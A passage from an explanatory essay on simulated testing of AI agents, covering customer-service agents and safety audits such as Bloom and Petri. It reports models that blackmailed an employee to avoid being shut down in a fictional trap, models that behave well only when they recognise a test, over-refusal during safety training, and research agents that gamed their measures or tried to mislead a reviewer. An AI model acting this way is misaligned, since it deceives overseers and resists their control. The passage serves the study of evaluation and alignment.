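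| V4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | 96.10 | |

From V0 to V5, the pass rate rose by about six scenarios out of 559, which could easily be chance. Bad cases fell from about 36 to 11, which is much less likely to be chance. A team that looked only at the pass rate would have seen almost no progress in five rounds. It would also have overrated V0, which passed 93.0% of scenarios, compared with 79.0% for the untrained Gemma model. V0 had slightly more bad cases than that model (6.42% against 5.59%), and customers rated it below GPT-5.4. Imitation had taught V0 to complete the procedures but not to avoid errors.

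The bad cases in the table come from simulated conversations, so the fall to 1.97% doesn't measure how often real customers' conversations go wrong. In the last column, which is the relevant one for customers, V4 and V5 did slightly better than GPT-5.4, but the differences are well within chance. In the last period, V5 appeared to do better than GPT-5.4 on food quality and worse on refunds and compensation, though few customers in each group left ratings. V5 also cut the median reply time by 27.7%, and switching completely to V5 would lower the cost per service order by 70.5%.

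Simulated and live results don't move together closely enough for one to replace the other. V1 improved on every simulated measure, but its live gap to GPT-5.4 widened from 4.6 points to 8.0. From V3 to V4, the combined score rose by only 0.11, while the live gap narrowed by 3.5 points. Ratings were scarce in the early periods, which may explain part of the mismatch. Over all six versions, the correlation between the combined score and live performance relative to GPT-5.4 is about 0.71. That is similar to Nubank's figure, with the advantage that it uses customers' ratings. But both measures improved over time, and Meituan's release rule doesn't allow the combined score to fall.

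The study has other limitations. Engineers changed the software around the model between versions, although GPT-5.4 received the same changes. The team chose V5 from four training variants by their scores on the same 559 scenarios, so those scores probably overstate its performance a little. Unlike Nubank, the team also hasn't measured how closely its simulated customers resemble real ones.

### Two training methods that collapsed

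Meituan's team also tried two common ways of training V4 on the same corrected decisions. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate the corrected text. The resulting model produced tool calls without stopping, and the team rejected it after testing a single scenario. The second, direct preference optimisation, trains the model to prefer the correction to the original mistake. The resulting agent handed every difficulty to someone else, usually by transferring the customer in its first reply.

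The agent that said almost nothing had a bad-case rate of 1.88%, lower than V5's, because it had few chances to make mistakes, but its pass rate was only 15.1%. It resembles the τ-bench agent that does nothing, and a developer who measured only bad cases would have preferred it to V5. Simulation had its clearest effect here, where it kept two broken agents from reaching customers.

The team attributes both failures to the small number of corrections. Training on a few hundred fixed texts can shift the whole model towards their wording, while nothing keeps its other behaviour from changing. The same kind of imitation had worked for V0, which had about fifty times as much data. With the informed copy, the training target stays close to what the model would write anyway, except where the correction matters.

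### Why Meituan gave no reward for success

*CARE* rejects the more obvious approach, reinforcement learning with a reward for good outcomes, because the team has no reward that tracks customer satisfaction. Most customers never leave a rating. Those who do leave it at the end, and it may reflect a late courier or cold food rather than the agent's work. Simulated customers can't give real ratings. Rewards that a program can calculate, such as for a correctly formatted tool call, have little to do with satisfaction, and an agent can learn to exploit an LLM judge.

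The argument fits the evidence that agents trained on a simulator's rewards can improve only with that simulator. But the team didn't train an agent that way for comparison, so the argument is untested. To test it, the team could have rewarded agents for passing its simulated scenarios, where code checks the outcome, and compared their live ratings with V5's.

The team wants to close the loop further. The model could propose its own corrections, which GPT-5.6 Sol now writes, while inspection and verification stay outside it. The agent could also continue the simulated conversation after a corrected decision, to practise recovering from a mistake. The first change seems fairly safe as long as the verifier is independent. The second would bring the simulated customer into training for the first time, so the agent might learn that customer's habits. The team also suggests letting the evaluator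 evolve along with the agent, which would make scores from different rounds harder to compare.

### Better replies without finished tasks

Both companies test whole conversations. A simpler test gives the agent a correct conversation up to some point and scores its next reply. Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) show in *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* that this simpler test can be misleading. At Dialpad, a business communications company, they had one copy of GPT-5 play the customer and another play the agent, and kept 1,027 conversations that two other LLMs approved. They fine-tuned four small models on these conversations and tested the models on 84 others.

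| Average over four models, or best model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Next written reply acceptable (average) | 33.2% | 58.4% |
| Next tool call acceptable (average) | 17.8% | 23.7% |
| Workflows with tools completed (best model) | 0 of 77 | 8 of 77 |
| Workflows fully successful according to a judge (best model) | 0 of 77 | 0 of 77 |

Most decisions were written replies, so better replies raised the overall score and hid the weak tool use. The single-turn test also corrects every mistake before the next decision, whereas an agent working alone has to continue from its mistakes. The best model made an acceptable decision 54.6% of the time, and the median conversation had six decisions. If each decision succeeded independently at that rate, all six would succeed in 2.6% of conversations. For all six to succeed in half of conversations, the model would need to make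 an acceptable decision 89% of the time.

The whole-conversation test was harsh. It accepted only the exact tool call in the reference conversation, allowed two retries, and used scripted customer messages that didn't respond to what the agent had written. Some of the calls it rejected may have been valid alternatives. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and no real customers took part. Even so, the contrast supports testing complete conversations and fits Meituan's experience with V0, which also learned by imitation. Meituan trains on single decisions, but it takes them from conversations that went wrong because of the agent's own mistakes, and it tests the trained agent on complete conversations.

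### What simulation did and what customers did

Nubank's developers used simulation to narrow 29 configurations to one, find faults in time to fix them, and try ideas they would never have tried on customers. They still needed real customers to learn whether the chosen agent was better. The simulator also depended on customer data, because the team configured it with thousands of real conversations and built the judges from analysts' labels on real chats.

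Meituan used simulation mainly to screen out bad versions. The improvements started with real customer conversations, which supplied the material for V0 and then the mistakes used to improve each later version. Because the simulator supplied no training examples, the agent had little opportunity to adapt to the simulator's quirks. That may be one reason live satisfaction eventually caught up, though the study didn't test this.

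A hotel that hasn't opened yet could copy Meituan's frozen scenarios and simulated business, but it wouldn't have Meituan's supply of real mistakes. Nubank's way of comparing candidates would be easier to adopt, though the simulator would be less accurate until the first guests arrive. Neither company released an agent based on its simulated score alone, so their results are evidence for simulation followed by a live test, but not for skipping the live test.

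## Can the same loop be used to train and test models for safe behaviour?

Nubank and Meituan could check their simulated results against customers' ratings. Ratings can't provide that check when the requirement is that a model must not flatter or deceive people, because a flattered user may give a high rating and a deceived one doesn't know that anything is wrong. Checking a database usually doesn't help either, because the failure is in what the model wrote. AI companies still use the same loop to test for such behaviour, and increasingly to train models to avoid it.

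### From a description to a score

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a program that builds a test from a description of a behaviour. One of their examples is "delusional sycophancy", in which a model confirms or encourages a user's delusion instead of keeping the conversation grounded in reality. Bloom works in four stages:

1. A model reads the description and any example transcripts, and works out how the behaviour would appear in a conversation.
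2. It invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt for the model under test. The user might believe that they can communicate telepathically with their pet.
3. A model plays the user and makes up the results of any tool calls. It adapts to the replies and keeps trying to bring the behaviour out until it succeeds or runs out of turns.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared, and a second judge summarises the whole set.

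The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more, so lower is better. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours this way, and preparing the tests took only a few days. In that comparison, Claude Opus 4.1 ran every stage, so one LLM was the entire simulated evaluator and nothing would have corrected it if it misread the description.

Researchers have to specify which behaviour Bloom should test for. But Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, released a companion tool called Petri in October 2025 that explores behaviour more broadly. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation, and an "auditor" model plays the users and tools. The auditor can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A judge then scores the transcript for many kinds of misbehaviour.

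Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced the second version in January, with 181 such instructions. Anthropic ran each instruction with two auditors and had three judges from different companies score every transcript, for 1,086 scores per model. Using different judges is a sensible precaution because LLM judges favour models that resemble them.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. With the third version, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that other developers would regard the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* now turns a description into scenarios and judging criteria, and Petri runs the conversations.

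### Do the scores agree with people's?

To check Bloom's judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Agreement was best for very low and very high scores. This is encouraging, but the transcripts covered 12 behaviours, and about three per behaviour is too few to tell how well the judge handles any particular one. The researchers had also refined the judge's prompt by studying mistakes these two models made.

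Bloom's developers also had a second check that is rarely available to customer-service developers, because they could add a known fault to a model. They used system prompts to give models ten odd habits, such as flattery or growing more cheerful during a conversation, and hid those prompts from the judge. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the original for nine of the habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the original model already showed about as often as the altered one.

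However, the researchers used the same description to instruct the altered model and to tell Bloom what to look for. The experiment therefore shows that Bloom can find behaviour that matches its description, but not that the description captures what the researchers were worried about. Prompted behaviour is also probably easier to spot than a slight tendency left over from training.

A low score can also mean that the simulated user wasn't good at provoking the behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.1 played the user, the increasingly cheerful model scored about 6 points higher than the original. When GPT-5 played the user in the same scenarios, the difference was about 1 point. In a test of whether models favour themselves when they act as judges, changing how much the evaluator reasoned changed most of the ranking, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased throughout.

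### Models that recognise the test

An agent that realised Marta Klein was simulated would still have to handle her refund correctly to pass. But an agent can often pass a safety test just by not doing something harmful, so a model that recognised the test could hold back there and still cause harm in real use.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of the audit's conversations as tests and always behaves well in them. In the rest, and with real users, it deceives people at a rate q. The audit then measures

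(1 − r) × q

If r is 60% and q is 10%, the audit reports 4%. If a newer version recognises 90% of the tests, the reported rate falls to 1%, although the model deceives real users as often as before. A loop that trains on the audit's score would reward this change. The improvement is specific to the simulator, like the gains in customer service, but here the model only has to recognise that it is talking to a simulator, without learning that simulator's habits.

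Of the 16 models that Gupta and colleagues tested, four repeatedly showed signs of recognising the tests: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4. For Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of self-favouring rose slightly after discarding conversations that the judge considered unrealistic or invalid, or in which it judged that the model had recognised the test. Discarding conversations for test recognition helps only if the model mentions its suspicion, often in its written reasoning.

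Anthropic tried to make Petri's conversations more realistic. Some clues that a conversation is a test come from the scenario itself, such as giving the model unusual authority or access to secrets, and removing them would defeat its purpose. Others are avoidable, such as tools that return inconsistent results or users who behave implausibly. Anthropic rewrote the instructions with more background detail and added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite an implausible message before the model under test receives it.

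On Claude models, stated recognition fell by a median of 21.7% with the new instructions, 37.2% with the classifier, and 47.3% with both, so about half of it remained even with both. Anthropic expects that unstated recognition also fell, but has no firm evidence.

Greater realism also led several models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The transcripts suggest that some missed the opportunity, which the auditor now introduced later and surrounded with routine material. A lower misbehaviour score can therefore mean that a model behaves better, recognises the test, or overlooks the opportunity.

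An add-on called *Dish* makes audits more realistic by running them inside real coding products, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, with their own system prompts and tools. The auditor still plays the user. Meridian Labs also has Bloom's judge score every conversation for scenario realism and for signs that the model recognised the test, so researchers can see when a good result deserves less trust.

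### Training on the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a model learning to pass a safety test without becoming safer in general. In a fictional scenario, a model that works with a company's emails learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the employee responsible is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed the employee.

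Anthropic's researchers first had Claude generate thousands of similar traps, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They tested the trained model on three kinds of trap: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the three traps |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
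| Similar traps, with the model resisting | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar traps, with the model also explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, on a larger scale | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

To get the explanations, the researchers generated the answers with added instructions about honesty, openness and deference to people, then removed the instructions before training. Showing the model why it should resist worked much better than only showing it that it should.

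The last two rows look equally good, but in a separate automated audit, training on the traps didn't reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best of those compared. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, so these conversations barely resemble the test. A developer who measured only the three traps would have had no reason to prefer the advice data except its smaller size.

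Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. Its training included traps of this kind and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those in its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere.

Much of the benefit came from the quality of the answers. A model rewrote each one to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. When the answers kept the advice format but weren't rewritten, misbehaviour in the traps was 19%, hardly better than with no added training.

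The researchers also trained a model on fictional stories of AI systems behaving well and on documents about the constitution. This reduced the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The separate audit serves as a second simulator, with the same limits as in customer service. It is also automated and belongs to Anthropic, so "carried further" means further into simulated situations. The experiment is still strong evidence about the choice of training data, because the audit found a difference between two methods that the original test rated the same.

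### Agents that look for the remedies

Kutasov and colleagues chose the remedies themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also gave that job to agents. They chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy and prompt injection, where a model follows an instruction hidden in material it is processing. For each failure, they picked a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) that clearly had it.

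Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote a short description of a training method, and submitted the code to a monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests. The agents knew the tests' names but never had their questions. For each test, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

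(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The program then took the geometric mean over the tests. The result is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent can't succeed by fixing one and ignoring the others. It also disqualified models that had become significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), gives the best result for each failure. The agents achieved 82% of the possible improvement on deception, 96% on gaming a reward and only 26% on sycophancy. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents didn't know about. Chen and colleagues then picked one leading method per failure by its score on that hidden test and audited it with Petri, which they hadn't used to choose it. The chosen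 methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure and conversation length.

The variety of tests seems to have been important. When Chen and colleagues gave agents a single prompt-injection test to improve on, the best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that test and 69.4% on the hidden test, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two related tests. In a larger trial with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, three groups of agents each improved scores on the one test they had. On average, their best methods barely changed the scores on three other tests.

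For two failures, the researchers also audited methods from different positions in the ranking. The table gives Petri scores on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Position of the method on the agents' tests | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

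Methods in the middle of the ranking already achieved almost all the improvement seen in the audit. Developing a middling method into the winner added little or nothing, as one would expect if the later gains were specific to the tests. Chen and colleagues point out that four methods per failure are too few to establish this, and that such small models may have had little room left to improve.

The winning methods probably also made the models worse at following instructions. Scores for this fell with all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods still passed the check on general ability because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

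### When the audit becomes the target

Two further experiments used Petri's score as the goal. Twelve agents spent a week on each of two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The easiest way to look safe is to refuse everything, much as an agent that never acts can pass many refund tests. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any version that refused harmless requests more often, wrote nonsense, showed more signs of recognising the test, or became significantly worse on any of the ten behaviours.

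On the smaller model, the best version within these limits scored 21.6. A score of 20 could mean an improvement of about a fifth on every behaviour. Another version scored 48.0 and was safer on nine of the ten behaviours, but it refused too many harmless requests. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. Without the limit on over-refusal, the loop would have selected a less helpful model and reported a much larger gain in safety.

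The limit on test recognition gives weaker protection. A judge looks for statements in which the model shows that it knows it is being tested, and both untrained models made almost none. A model that recognised the test without saying so would pass this check.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best data set had only 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap on Petri. The released Claude Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. The 65% is remarkable for so little data, but it is the best result from many attempts that were guided and scored by the same audit. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

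The agents also tried to game the measures. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods (2.4%), some for more than one reason. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In 10, it built training data that imitated a test's format, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer. Only the resubmissions gained anything, and none of the 39 became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the suspected cases, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that the same model could recognise.

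These experiments had tests to rely on. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers the wider practice of leaving safety research to agents, and argues that it could convince researchers that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work. This could happen, for example, if the agents make the same errors.

### Rare failures and the case for simulated audits

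A customer-service agent that fails one conversation in a thousand may be good enough, but for a model that might blackmail someone, the worst cases matter much more than the average. If a model has ten million conversations a day and seriously deceives the user in one out of every million, it deceives ten people a day. A test of 300 ordinary conversations would have only a 0.03% chance of including at least one such case.

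This is also the best argument for audits that deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. If the auditor's situations make the same deception a thousand times more likely, there is a 26% chance of finding it in 300 conversations. However, the audit then no longer estimates how often the failure happens in ordinary use. As Anthropic notes, Petri's absolute scores depend on how many of its instructions could provoke a behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary, so the scores are more useful for comparing models.

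A search can still miss failures that nobody has thought of. Chen and colleagues' agents need a test before they can improve anything, and new or very rare failures don't have one. Chen and colleagues suggest automatically building a realistic test from a few transcripts whenever someone finds a new failure. This would bring in evidence from outside the loop, as Meituan did with its agent's mistakes.

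Simulated audits are better than waiting for real incidents. Nubank could try a new agent on some of its customers because a bad reply about a lost card does limited harm, but no responsible developer would release two versions of a model to compare how often they blackmail people. Simulated audits can also cover situations that few users have yet put a model in, such as running a company's email without supervision.

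This worked for the blackmail problem. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic audited during training, and the audit helped uncover the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues traced it largely to safety training that was almost entirely chat, with no examples of a model using tools. That gave them something to fix, and Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 0% on the blackmail tests. They don't treat that score as proof of safety, and say their audits can't yet rule out situations in which the model would choose to do catastrophic harm.
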